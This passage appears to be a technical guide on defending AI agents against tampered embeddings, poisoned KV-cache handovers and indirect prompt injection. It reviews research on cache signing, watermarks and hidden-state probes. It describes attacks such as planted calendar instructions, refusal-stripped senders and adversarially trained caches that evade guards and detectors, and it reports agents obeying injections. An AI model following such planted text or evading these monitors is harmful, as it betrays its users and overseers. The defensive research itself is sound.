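The ratio is the square of the summed variances along the data's main directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. For variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 36 / 18 = 2, so the data spread over about two directions rather than three. For AlphaEarth it is 13.3 out of 64, which suggests flagging vectors that stray far from those directions. However, the main directions change from place to place. The average alignment between the local main direction and the global one was 0.17, barely above the 0.125 expected by chance. A check therefore has to compare a vector with its own neighbourhood. It also can't assume that "wetter" is the same direction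 everywhere, because adding and subtracting vectors to change one property gave poor results.

An attacker could avoid all of these checks by copying a genuine vector from somewhere else. The copy has the right dimension and length, and its neighbours are genuine too. The owner can only expose it by comparing it with outside facts. Rahman found in earlier work that the vectors predict temperature and elevation with an R² close to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. If the vector for a mountain site predicts an elevation near sea level, something is wrong. This comparison would miss a swap between two nearby sites at the same height, even if one is forest and the other cleared land.

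None of the study's four research questions involves an attacker, so its results describe honest data. No result cited here shows how any of these checks performs on ready-made embeddings when someone is trying to evade it.

Recomputing a sample from the source is stronger, if the owner has both the source data and the same version of the encoder. Someone who gets AlphaEarth vectors from a reseller could instead download a sample from Google and compare the numbers. If a fraction f of the vectors is false, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

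1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the vectors are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If an attacker changed only ten of 12.1 million vectors, that chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. A better check for targeted tampering is to recompute the vectors of the few records a search returns before the agent acts on them.

### Handing over a KV cache

An agent can continue directly from another's KV cache if both run the same model. Besides the keys and values for text, the sender can include "latent thoughts", extra steps in which it feeds its hidden states back into itself. These steps produce no text, so nobody can read them.

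Developers use such channels because they can be faster and more accurate than text. In Liu, Zhang and colleagues' *Vision Wormhole* (2026), agents built on different vision-language models exchange vectors through the slot where a model normally receives an encoded image. Across six teams and nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 6.0 percentage points higher than with text, and the teams ran 1.69 times as fast.

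*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) examines what happens when one participant's cache is false. Several specialist agents each received different parts of the evidence for a question, then sent a coordinator a short written statement and their full KV cache. Using Qwen3-4B, the coordinator answered 22 of 65 questions correctly with the caches and 15 with the statements alone. That difference could be chance (p = 0.14), but on 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts, the coordinator scored 45.0% with the caches and 24.4% with the statements alone.

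The researchers then altered one specialist's latent thoughts and tested two defences. In one, a verifier read the written statements and removed specialists that looked unreliable. The other removed any specialist whose latent-thought keys were more than 1.25 times the median size of its peers' keys. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 65.

| Change to one specialist's cache | No defence | Verifier reads the statements | Size check |
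|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 0 | 10 | 22 |
| Numbers multiplied by 8 | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Harmful change of normal size | 5 | Not reported | 5 |

Without an attack, the coordinator gave 21 correct answers in these runs, so differences of a few answers mean little. The verifier did poorly because the statements still looked plausible. The size check caught every specialist in the first two rows and none in the last.

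In that last case, the attacker had full access to the coordinator's model and computed a new change for every question. Reusing a change from a neighbouring question did much less harm, leaving 16 correct answers. When the attacker prepared for a trained detector, the detector rejected none of the 65 altered caches, and the coordinator did slightly worse than when the researchers removed a specialist at random. Length checks on embeddings probably have the same weakness, since whoever writes the numbers can also choose their size.

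### Signing the cache

A signed manifest lets the receiver check a cache without judging its numbers. In Brito and Baquero's design, the sender lists its identity, the session, the model, a hash of the written statement, the cache's dimensions and a hash of its contents. It then computes a code from this list and a secret key, using the standard method HMAC-SHA256. The receiver holds the same key and repeats the computation. If anyone has changed the cache or the list in transit, the codes don't match and the receiver rejects the cache.

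The system accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 tampered ones. This test replayed recorded details of the caches because the earlier experiments hadn't saved their full contents. In separate tests on actual numbers, the system rejected a cache with a single changed value and one from the wrong session. This kind of cryptography should give perfect scores, so the results are evidence that the software works, not that false caches are easy to recognise.

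The receiver also needs a rule for what to do after a rejection. Dropping the rejected cache and using the others gave 22 correct answers out of 65, while substituting the specialist's written statement gave 12. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the two rules gave 45 and 46 correct answers.

If two firms share a key, either could have produced the authentication code, so it can't settle a dispute about who sent a harmful cache. A public-key signature would be better in this case, because only the sender can create it and anyone can check it.

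Neither kind of signature shows that the cache was honest when the sender signed it. Brito and Baquero say that a compromised sender can sign a poisoned state. In one of their tests, a specialist argued for a false answer and computed its cache accordingly. The coordinator's score fell from 21 to 15, and it gave the attacker's preferred answer to 27 questions. All of those caches would have passed a manifest check. A verifier that read the written statements removed 33 of the 65 lying specialists but also 89 of the 188 honest ones, and the score fell further, to 13.

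Signatures are still worth requiring because they let the agent reject caches from unknown senders and trace each accepted cache to a known sender, whose key the owner can revoke if something goes wrong.

### A watermark inside the numbers

In *KVMARK*, Beheshti and Xu (2026) try to close part of this gap by hiding a mark in the cache. Each agent has a secret key that selects 16 of the 128 entries in every key and value vector and gives each selected entry a plus or minus sign. The sender adds a small amount to the entries marked plus and subtracts it from those marked minus. A verifier with the same secret key multiplies the selected entries by their signs and averages the results.

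Suppose four entries are 0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4, and their signs are +, −, − and +. Without a mark, multiplying each entry by its sign and averaging gives 0.05. A mark of 0.1 adds 0.1 times each sign, so the entries become 0.6, −0.3, 0 and −0.3, and the average rises to 0.15. Over thousands of entries, the original numbers mostly cancel out and the mark remains. KVMARK converts the average into a similarity score and accepts any cache that scores above 0.01.

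The mark is easy to find with the right secret. Over 1,500 handovers between four agents running Qwen3-4B, untouched caches scored at least 0.291 with the right secret and at most 0.007 with a wrong one. Accuracy on four benchmarks changed by between −2.0 and +1.2 points, which is consistent with chance.

Beheshti and Xu also report 100% detection under every tampering attack they tried, but the verifier detected the mark, not the tampering. The next table shows average scores and the agents' accuracy on school mathematics problems. DiffMean, an attack from an earlier study, pushes a cache in a direction learned from successful attacks.

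| What happened to the cache | Score | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.307 | 92.4 |
| Harmless compression to 8 bits | 0.296 | 93.0 |
| DiffMean, strength 1 | 0.306 | 86.8 |
| DiffMean, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1.4 |
| Random noise in the values, strength 0.5 | 0.291 | 0.0 |
| Random noise in keys and values, strength 4 | 0.036 | 1.0 |

Every score is above 0.01, so by the paper's rule the receiver would accept all of these caches, including those that left the agents unable to answer anything. Raising the threshold wouldn't fix this, because a threshold high enough to reject DiffMean (0.302) would also reject harmless compression (0.296) and many untouched caches, which averaged 0.294 on the last handover.

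The claim that KVMARK can locate tampering has a similar problem. KVMARK identified all 17 altered network layers without a false alarm, but the test compared each altered cache with its own untouched copy, which a receiver doesn't have.

KVMARK does better at two other tasks. Tying the secret to the user's question reduced an attacker's success at reusing an old cache from all 500 attempts to 1. KVMARK can also reveal an agent that ignores its input and invents a replacement. Because a cache only grows as it passes along the chain, earlier agents' marks should remain at the end. The verifier found the first agent's mark in all 500 normal runs, but in at most 5 of 500 when a later agent discarded its input, even if that agent added a valid mark of its own.

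A signed hash of the original part of the cache could support much the same check. It would reject every altered cache in the table and also the compressed one, so the sender has to compress the cache before signing it.

Beheshti and Xu acknowledge that an agent will pass the check if it reads its input, adds something harmful and marks the result correctly. Their method also requires all agents to use the same model architecture. Speed may be another obstacle, since adding the mark took 224 milliseconds and checking it took 154 for a cache of only 14 tokens. They say the time grows in proportion to length, so without faster code a 1,400-token cache would take roughly 22 seconds to mark and 15 to check.

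### When a different model has read the text

The logistics company may well run a different model from the purchasing office. If so, a trained converter called a mapper can translate one model's cache into numbers the other can use. The receiving model processes only what comes after the handover and never encodes the original text.

Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent-in-the-Middle* that handing over another model's cache bypasses defences trained into the receiver. They tested Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 trained to ignore instructions in material marked as data. When this model read the documents directly, it obeyed 0.4% of the instructions planted in them. When a smaller, undefended model read the same documents and handed over its cache, the receiver obeyed between 26.2% and 29.7% with four mappers built in the standard way, and 44.2% with the worst of the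 eight mappers tried.

Baser and colleagues also had the undefended Llama 3.1 process the documents, then passed its cache straight to Meta-SecAlign-8B. This needs no mapper because the two models share an architecture. Meta-SecAlign-8B followed 31.9% of the instructions, so poor translation isn't the main cause. The defence evidently depends on how the trained model encodes the text, but here the undefended model had encoded it. Meta-SecAlign-8B's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so an ordinary quality test wouldn't reveal the problem.

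This result shows the limit of signatures more clearly than the case of a compromised sender does. Suppose the logistics agent reads a carrier's web page that contains a planted instruction. The agent computes its cache correctly and signs it, and nobody alters the cache in transit. Every statement in the manifest is true, but the purchasing assistant may still follow the planted instruction.

A dishonest sender can do more harm by switching models. Baser and colleagues replaced the sending model with a public version that someone had modified to remove its refusals. The share of harmful requests that the receiver answered then rose by 16.3 to 45.4 percentage points in all 24 combinations of models and mappers. Listing the model's name in a manifest wouldn't prevent this, since a dishonest sender can write any name. The receiver would need remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies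 what software a distant machine is running.

The same study proposes HandoffGuard, a small trained correction that the receiver applies to each incoming cache, meant to make it respond as if it had read the text itself. When the caches came from the sender without refusals, a mild version brought the share of harmful requests the receiver answered to within 4.5 points of its normal level. When the caches carried planted instructions, the mild version reduced how often the receiver followed them from 29.6% to 10.0%, and a strict version reduced it to 0%.

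Both versions did this largely by refusing. The strict one refused 94% of the inputs with planted instructions and 18% of the clean ones. At that rate, the purchasing assistant would lose nearly one in five honest stock reports. An attacker who had the guard's weights could train a sender to get past the strict version. The receivers then answered 73.3% to 87.5% of harmful requests, compared with 18.8% to 30.0% when they read the requests themselves. Baser and colleagues say the guard doesn't replace authenticating the source.

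The owner could also run a probe on the hidden states the assistant computes from an accepted cache. These states may differ from those it computes from text, so a probe trained only on text would need to be tested again.

### Asking for the text as well

Requiring a readable copy adds almost nothing to the bandwidth. A page of text takes a few kilobytes, whereas the caches in Brito and Baquero's main test averaged 279 megabytes per question. The main drawback is the time needed to write the text, if it doesn't exist yet, and to process it again. A team that works from text alone may also lose accuracy. Liu and colleagues gained 6.0 points by not relying on text alone.

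The text copy protects the assistant only if the assistant works from it. If the assistant checks the text and then works from the cache, an attacker can send harmless text with a harmful cache. A manifest can prove that the sender supplied the two together, but not that they match. If the assistant works from the text instead, its text cleaners and training apply again, as they did when Meta-SecAlign-8B obeyed only 0.4% of planted instructions.

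When both agents run the same model, the receiver can also compute a cache from the text and compare it with the one it received, allowing for small rounding differences. To do this, it needs the sender's complete input and has to repeat any latent thoughts. Recomputing every cache would cancel the saving, but checking a random tenth of handovers would keep most of it. A sender that poisoned 20 handovers would then have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of none of them being checked. A sender that poisoned only one would have a 90% chance of avoiding a check, so the assistant should always recompute the cache before placing a large order.

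The logistics agent doesn't need a hidden channel, because stock levels and delivery dates are a few numbers that it can send as text in fixed fields for the assistant to check. Caches make more sense between agents that the purchasing office runs itself, provided the agent reading outside material has the same defences as the one that acts on it. For the catalogue, the assistant can use the supplied embeddings to find candidates, then read the pages for the shortlisted pumps before it recommends one.

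## Building a probe on the agent's hidden states

Everything the purchasing assistant takes in passes through its hidden states, so one probe there can check web pages, saved notes and other agents' caches. The probe leaves the model unchanged and adds very little computation, because the model has to produce the hidden states anyway. Most of the work is deciding what to train the probe on and which hidden states to read.

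### From hidden state to score

A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state, plus a constant called the bias. For a hidden state h, weights w and bias b,

score = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying each weight by the matching number in h and adding up the results. Suppose the weights are (0.5, 1, 1) and the bias is −2. After the assistant reads one web page, its hidden state is (2, −1, 3), so the score is 1 − 1 + 3 − 2 = 1. After another page the state is (2, −1, 1), and the score is −1. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags the first page and passes the second.

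Most probes convert the score to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which gives 0.73 for the first page and 0.27 for the second. Training starts with arbitrary weights and compares the probe's probabilities with the correct labels. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave the correct label. For the first page, the penalty is 0.31 if the page contains an injection and 1.31 if it's harmless. The training program adjusts the weights and bias until the average penalty stops falling.

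The probe measures only how far a hidden state lies along one direction, even though real hidden states have thousands of entries. The states (2, −1, 3) and (6, −1, 1) differ a great deal, but both score 1 because the difference between them is at right angles to the weights.

### What to label

Suppose the calendar entry tells the assistant to email the price list to a stranger, and the assistant ignores it. This is a positive example for a probe that detects exposure to injected instructions, but a negative one for a probe that detects obedience to them.

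Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, chose to detect exposure to an attack. They labelled each point just before an agent's next message or tool call as positive if the latest tool reply contained an attack. These labels are easy to get right because the testers know where they planted the attacks. But many alarms will concern attacks that would have failed anyway. Gemma-4-31B, one of the models they tested, obeyed only 6.9% of the hardest attacks.

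Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, labelled runs as "hijacked" or "aligned" according to what the agent did. These labels seem closer to what a defender cares about, but they require examples of an agent reading an injection and resisting it. Three of their nine models obeyed the attacker in all 576 test scenarios. The aligned runs for those models can only have come from tasks without an injection, so the probe may have learned to recognise exposure to an injection rather than obedience to it.

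Exposure is the more practical label for a first check because it allows an alarm before the agent has decided anything. However, an exposure probe could also fire on instructions the user wants the agent to follow. For example, if the user has told the agent to do whatever Maria put in the calendar, the probe could fire on Maria's request for a taxi. The training data should therefore include authorised instructions like this, labelled harmless.

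### Which network layer to read

The best layer to probe differs from model to model. Dong and colleagues found the strongest signal at layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. Zhu and colleagues found best layers ranging from layer 2 in Mistral-7B to layer 53 in Qwen2.5-32B. Researchers usually train a separate probe on every layer and compare the probes on examples not used in training.

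The choice of those examples matters, as Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) found in *Get my drift?* when they varied the harmless ones. On their main test, probes at layers 7 and 23 of Phi-3 3.8B had AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.998, respectively. The researchers then built a harder test in which the attacks and the harmless passages contained the same questions. The attacks told the model to answer the question, while the harmless passages merely mentioned it, in phrases such as "you may be wondering". The layer 7 probe's AUROC fell to 0.577, little better than chance, while the layer 23 probe's was 0.997.

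Anyone choosing a layer using only the first test could easily have picked layer 7. For the purchasing assistant, suitable harmless examples would include emails full of requests to colleagues and product pages that tell customers to order by Friday.

The layer should also be chosen on different examples from those used to report the result. Dong and colleagues picked each model's best layer on the same held-out data they used for their headline scores, which biases those scores somewhat upward.

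### Which token position to read

Zhu and colleagues compared probes at what they call the tool-input position, where a tool's reply enters the context, with probes at the function call, where the model commits to using a tool. They set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of aligned runs, then counted how many hijacked runs it caught.

| Model | Caught at the function call (%) | Caught at the tool input (%) |
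|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.0 | 97.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.0 | 98.7 |

The earlier position is better for all three models, and it lets the system stop the agent before the agent writes a harmful call. The system can also intercept a call after the model writes it, because separate software carries it out, but by then the probe misses more attacks. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in the two models they examined. The signal was strongest near the marker that opens the assistant's turn, could persist through the model's reasoning, and weakened once the model had written its tool call. The hidden states at that stage may mostly represent the call itself and no longer its cause.

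The near-perfect scores in the right-hand column are weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks or attacks. All the runs came from the banking tasks in AgentDojo, with 16 user requests, nine attacker goals and four styles of attack. Zhu and colleagues used 80% of the runs for training and 20% for testing. The advantage of the earlier position is more convincing, because both positions were scored on the same test.

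The study also found that six text-based defences did not make Qwen2.5-14B obey fewer attacks, which is why a defender might use hidden states instead. The model obeyed 97.4% of the attacks without a defence and between 98.4% and 100% with each of the six, which included paraphrasing and a judge model.

### One state, or the change between two

A user's own request is also an instruction, and it affects the hidden state. Suppose a buyer asks the assistant to do several things at once, and the state is (2, 1, 2) before the assistant has opened any page. The probe from the first example would give this state a score of 2 and raise a false alarm.

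TaskTracker, the method that Abdelnabi and colleagues developed, avoids this by subtracting the state before the external text from the state after it:

change = h(request and external text) − h(request alone)

If a harmless page moves the state to (2, 1, 2.2), the change is (0, 0, 0.2). If a page with an injection moves it to (2.2, 1.5, 4), the change is (0.2, 0.5, 2). A probe with weights (0.5, 1, 1) and a bias of −1 scores these changes at −0.8 and 1.6, so it flags only the second page.

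Both readings come from the last token of the input. To strengthen the signal, TaskTracker ends the input with an instruction to list the requests the model is about to carry out. The model never writes the list, because the method only needs the hidden state from which it would begin writing. This takes less computation than generating text. In a preliminary test on Mistral-7B, probes on single layers worked equally well without the added instruction.

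Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on ordinary tasks and trivia questions inserted into encyclopaedia paragraphs, with no malicious instructions. They tested it on malicious instructions, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) and programming tasks. At the best layer, the AUROC was at least 0.99 on all six models. It was 0.934 on a private Microsoft collection with longer documents, several languages, subtler wording and synthetic emails. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989, compared with 0.959 for a commercial classifier also trained on similar data. The improvement from retraining is a good reason to include some of the agent's own traffic in the training set.

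The change in hidden states was about the same size whether or not the model carried out the injected task, so TaskTracker also detects exposure to an injection. In some models, the change was smaller for long jailbreaks than for short instructions, possibly because a long injected passage stands out less from the surrounding text.

An agent that reads ten documents in a row needs a new baseline state for each one. If the system always subtracted the state recorded at the start of the job, legitimate changes would build up and could look like an attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest treating every turn as a separate request followed by data, but their experiments used single exchanges.

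### Multi-turn agents and unfamiliar attacks

Dong and colleagues tested single-state probes on agents that work over many turns. They combined AgentDojo's four task areas with four sets of agent instructions and six attacks, which gave 92 usable settings. They trained the probes on eight of these. The strictest test used 16 settings in which the task area, the instructions and the attack were all new to the probe.

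On that test, the best probe for each of eight open models had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. Probes with random weights averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. Model size made little difference. Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, reached 0.979, and Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion, reached 0.977. A GLM-5.2 probe trained on only one setting reached 0.944, and a Qwen3-8B probe trained on only 256 examples reached 0.909. A Qwen3-8B probe trained on English text scored 0.940 on a Chinese version of the benchmark.

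The researchers also had a language model rewrite injections repeatedly until they succeeded. On the two models tested, the probes separated these successful attacks from harmless inputs with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. However, the rewriting was designed only to fool the agent, not to lower the probe's score. An attacker who could see that score would be much harder to detect.

These results mean an agent can obey an injection even when its hidden states clearly mark the text as one. Dong and colleagues examined the written reasoning in 634 turns where the probe had detected an attack. The agent commonly either failed to mention the risk or mentioned it and followed the injection anyway. When the agent reasoned to a proper defence, the attack failed 92.9% of the time.

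For agents whose hidden states are inaccessible, Dong and colleagues fed the transcripts through Qwen3-8B and applied its probe. This probe did about as well as the probes built for those agents. The purchasing office could therefore run a small open model alongside a commercial one and probe the small one. Because the probe relies on the small model's representations, it could miss an instruction that only the larger model can decode.

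### Long inputs

Probes for other purposes often average the scores of every token, which fails badly on long inputs. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 8 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 50-token message, the average is (80 − 40) / 50 = 0.8, which is above a threshold of 0. If the same ten tokens appear in a 1,000-token document, the average is (80 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.91, and the probe misses the request.

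Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured this effect in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden among code from public repositories. The harmless long inputs, which they built in a similar way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

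| Method | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long inputs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Linear probe, highest point of a moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0 | 44.0 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the input | 6.1 | 0.7 |

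An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but over hundreds of thousands of tokens even a weighted average can hide the signal. Using only the highest score avoids this, but a longer input has more tokens that might score highly by chance. One version of this probe flagged 44% of harmless long inputs.

The window method computes a weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest. A single odd token therefore has less influence, but a short harmful passage can still fill a window. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for further work. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs also reduced the miss rate, to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute.

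Nobody in this study planted instructions in a tool's reply, so the percentages don't apply directly to injection probes. The dilution problem should still apply, because an injection is also a small part of a long document. A probe that reads a single position after the document avoids averaging, but the model has to carry the signal to that position. Dong and colleagues limited their agents to 32,000 tokens of context.

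Kramár and colleagues also paired the probe with a prompted classifier, a language model asked to judge the input. The system accepts inputs whose probe score is below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends only those in between to the language model. If an assistant read 5,000 passages a day and sent 8% of them to the language model, it would make 400 extra model calls instead of 5,000.

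With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging about 8% of inputs, the probe and Flash together had a lower weighted error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The weighted error was 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. According to one caption in the paper, probes outperform language models, but in the main results the selected probe outperforms only Flash Lite. The probe's main advantage is its cost, which is less than a ten-thousandth of that of the language models.

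Pairing the probe with a second model doesn't help when an attack gets a very low probe score, because the attack never reaches the second model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them.

### Probes in products

Google has deployed misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini, according to Kramár and colleagues. Dong and colleagues cite OpenAI's activation classifier for requests on harmful topics and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifier as further examples. All three companies built these systems to catch users who ask for something dangerous. A probe that detects a user's request for malware may be useless against a line planted in a supplier's email.

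There is less public evidence of injection probes in products. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, a blog post on the launch of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. He says the attack success rate is about zero when the model's own training, "prompt injection probes" and Claude Code's Auto Mode are combined. That figure is for all three together, so we can't tell from it how much the probes contribute.

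### What to do when the probe fires

The simplest response is blocking, in which the system withholds the tool's reply or ends the task so that nothing further in the reply can influence the agent. Zhu and colleagues propose such a circuit breaker, but they measured only detection, not how many attacks or legitimate tasks it would stop. At their threshold, which has a 5% false alarm rate, blocking could often interrupt legitimate tasks. If the purchasing assistant reads six harmless tool replies during a job and false alarms occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Blocking is easier to justify when the next step would be a payment.

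Cleaning preserves more of the reply. The probe can trigger a sanitiser such as CommandSans, which then runs only on flagged replies. The sanitiser has to find the injection itself, because a probe at one position doesn't show which words raised the score. Abdelnabi and colleagues measured the change in hidden states word by word and found that it grew as the model read an injected instruction, so a sudden rise could show where to cut. They leave removal to future work. After cleaning, the model must reprocess the text, starting before the flagged reply, because its KV cache still contains the keys and values of the deleted words. The probe can then score the new hidden states, and the system can block the reply if it is still flagged.

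Asking the agent to reconsider has the best direct evidence. When Dong and colleagues' probe gives a probability above 0.5, the system starts the agent's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions, and the agent continues from there. The warning remains active for the next three turns. Dong and colleagues compared this with adding a safety reminder to every tool reply and with writing the warning at every turn. Each table cell gives attack success, then utility on harmless tasks, both in percent.

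| Model | No defence | Reminder in every tool reply | Warning at every turn | Warning when the probe fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 / 65.6 | 18.2 / 68.0 | 3.6 / 54.3 | 2.9 / 69.1 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 / 50.7 | 8.5 / 47.9 | 2.3 / 29.2 | 3.2 / 50.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2 / 93.8 | 7.6 / 90.7 | 2.7 / 82.6 | 3.0 / 88.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 / 92.4 | 0.1 / 89.0 | 0.0 / 82.4 | 0.0 / 89.7 |
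| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0 / 70.6 | 15.0 / 66.3 | 7.0 / 56.0 | 7.0 / 66.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9 / 91.4 | 0.0 / 93.5 | 0.0 / 91.1 | 0.0 / 91.8 |

The warning contributes most to stopping the attacks, and the probe mainly preserves utility by limiting how often the warning appears. A warning at every turn lowered Qwen3.5-2B's utility by 21.5 points, while the largest drop with the probe was 5.6 points, on Qwen3.5-9B. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the plain reminder worked about as well and needs no probe. Each utility figure comes from 291 runs of 97 tasks, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

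Reconsidering leaves the attacker's text in the context and relies on the agent to reason well about it. GPT-oss-20B still obeyed 7% of the attacks. The attacks were fixed in advance, and none was designed to defeat the probe or the warning. But a false alarm does little harm, because the agent still has the whole reply and can carry on with its task.

Passing the case to a second model requires an extra call and adds a delay, but it may let a harmless reply through unchanged. The second model needs the buyer's request as well as the tool's reply, or it can't distinguish Maria's taxi request from a stranger's. Like any model that reads untrusted text, it should have no tools. If its check is inconclusive, the assistant can continue with steps that are easy to reverse, such as comparing prices, and wait for the buyer's approval before it sends anything or pays.

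## Finding out what a probe has learned

A probe learns whatever separates its positive training examples from its negative ones, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 may be responding to something other than the injection. Suppose that in every training run the purchasing assistant reads two harmless records and then opens the planted calendar entry. The number of tool replies read so far then separates the examples as well as the presence of an injected instruction does. A probe that learned to count replies would raise a false alarm when the third record is harmless and could miss an injection in the first.

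Researchers call such a stand-in a shortcut. Testing on held-out runs from the same benchmark doesn't expose it, because the injection arrives at the same point in those runs too.

Probes that detect harmful chat requests have the same problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that such probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar datasets, but a classifier that only counted words usually exceeded 95%. The researchers replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. Most of the false alarms disappeared when they reworded the sentences, so the probes had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased.

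### A high score without the model

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) looked for shortcuts in probes built with Dong and colleagues' method. They recorded about 23,000 AgentDojo runs on each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

The standard training data contrasts points just after an injection with all other points in the same attacked runs, so the two groups also differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read.

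To measure how much these differences reveal, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers computed without the model. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool replies so far, and whether the latest message is a tool reply. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool reply, and all tool replies combined.

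This baseline had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in the applications it was trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, while the standard probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. The position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86, and the lengths accounted for the rest because an injection makes a tool reply longer. A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly on this test without detecting any injection. Real attackers have no reason to keep to AgentDojo's timing or length.

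### Changing one thing at a time

A better test holds the conversation fixed and changes only the text in the place where the attacker can write. Kale and Vishwanath compared five cases, which would look like this for the purchasing assistant's calendar:

| Case | What the calendar entry contains | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | A formatted message, apparently from the user, telling the assistant to email the price list to a stranger | Yes |
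| Plain-text attack | The same request without the formatting | Yes |
| Clean twin | The ordinary entry, at the same point in a run with no attack | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The same formatted message, but with a notice that a meeting has moved | No |
| Harmless instruction | "Please bring your laptop" | No |

A probe that flags the clean twin is responding to the moment in the conversation, and one that flags the look-alike is responding to the formatting. Against twins, the seven-number baseline's AUROC fell to 0.65–0.75.

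The researchers then added clean runs, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to the training data. These additions were small compared with the more than 12,000 negative examples in each model's standard data. The researchers added at most 584 look-alikes and 779 points from clean runs, plus repeated copies of the twins. No probe's training data included harmless instructions.

The next table shows the percentage of each case that the probes flagged at the default probability threshold of 0.5. The figures are medians over the six models. "Familiar" applications appeared in the training data, but nearly all the user tasks in the test were new.

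| Probe | Applications | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | Familiar | 80 | 98 | 90 | 98 |
| Refitted probe, same data | Familiar | 59 | 95 | 81 | 97 |
| Refitted probe, matched data | Familiar | 17 | 11 | 33 | 96 |
| Standard probe | New | 70 | 94 | 82 | 95 |
| Refitted probe, same data | New | 39 | 81 | 58 | 89 |
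| Refitted probe, matched data | New | 6 | 10 | 15 | 58 |

In familiar applications, false alarms on twins fell from 80% to 17% and those on look-alikes from 98% to 11%. The new examples account for only part of this drop, because Kale and Vishwanath also fitted the probe with an added penalty that keeps its weights small. The middle row for each setting separates the effects of the two changes. The new data alone reduced flagged twins from 59% to 17% and flagged look-alikes from 95% to 11%.

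Twins and look-alikes remove different shortcuts. With the network layer held fixed, adding only twins reduced the share of twins that the probe flagged from 57% to 22%, but it still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes reduced the share of look-alikes flagged from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. The source of the clean examples also matters, since with the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation, the probe still flagged 45% of twins.

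The correction for formatting carries over only partly to other formats. All the look-alikes in training used one attack template. When the researchers put harmless notices into two other templates, the probe trained with matched data flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 92% for the same kind of probe trained without it. Training look-alikes should therefore cover every format that the attack examples use.

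### Detection in new applications

With matched data, false alarms stayed low in new applications, but the probe missed many more plain-text attacks. This is partly a matter of the threshold, because its scores were lower overall in unfamiliar settings. To compare the probes fairly, Kale and Vishwanath also set each threshold so that it flagged 5% of clean twins, then counted the attacks caught:

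| Model, in new applications | Standard probe (%) | Probe with matched data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78 | 96 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 | 82 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91 | 91 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 62 | 58 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 59 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23 | 31 |

The matched data helped two models a lot and made little difference to the others. On Qwen3.5-9B both probes did poorly, even though its standard probe had an AUROC of 0.99 on the standard test. Training on three applications instead of two didn't help.

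For four of the six models, the agent had obeyed far fewer of the missed attacks than of the caught ones, so the misses are less dangerous than they seem from the percentages. The results in familiar applications may be somewhat inflated, because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker bank account or email address within an application, and a probe could learn to recognise it.

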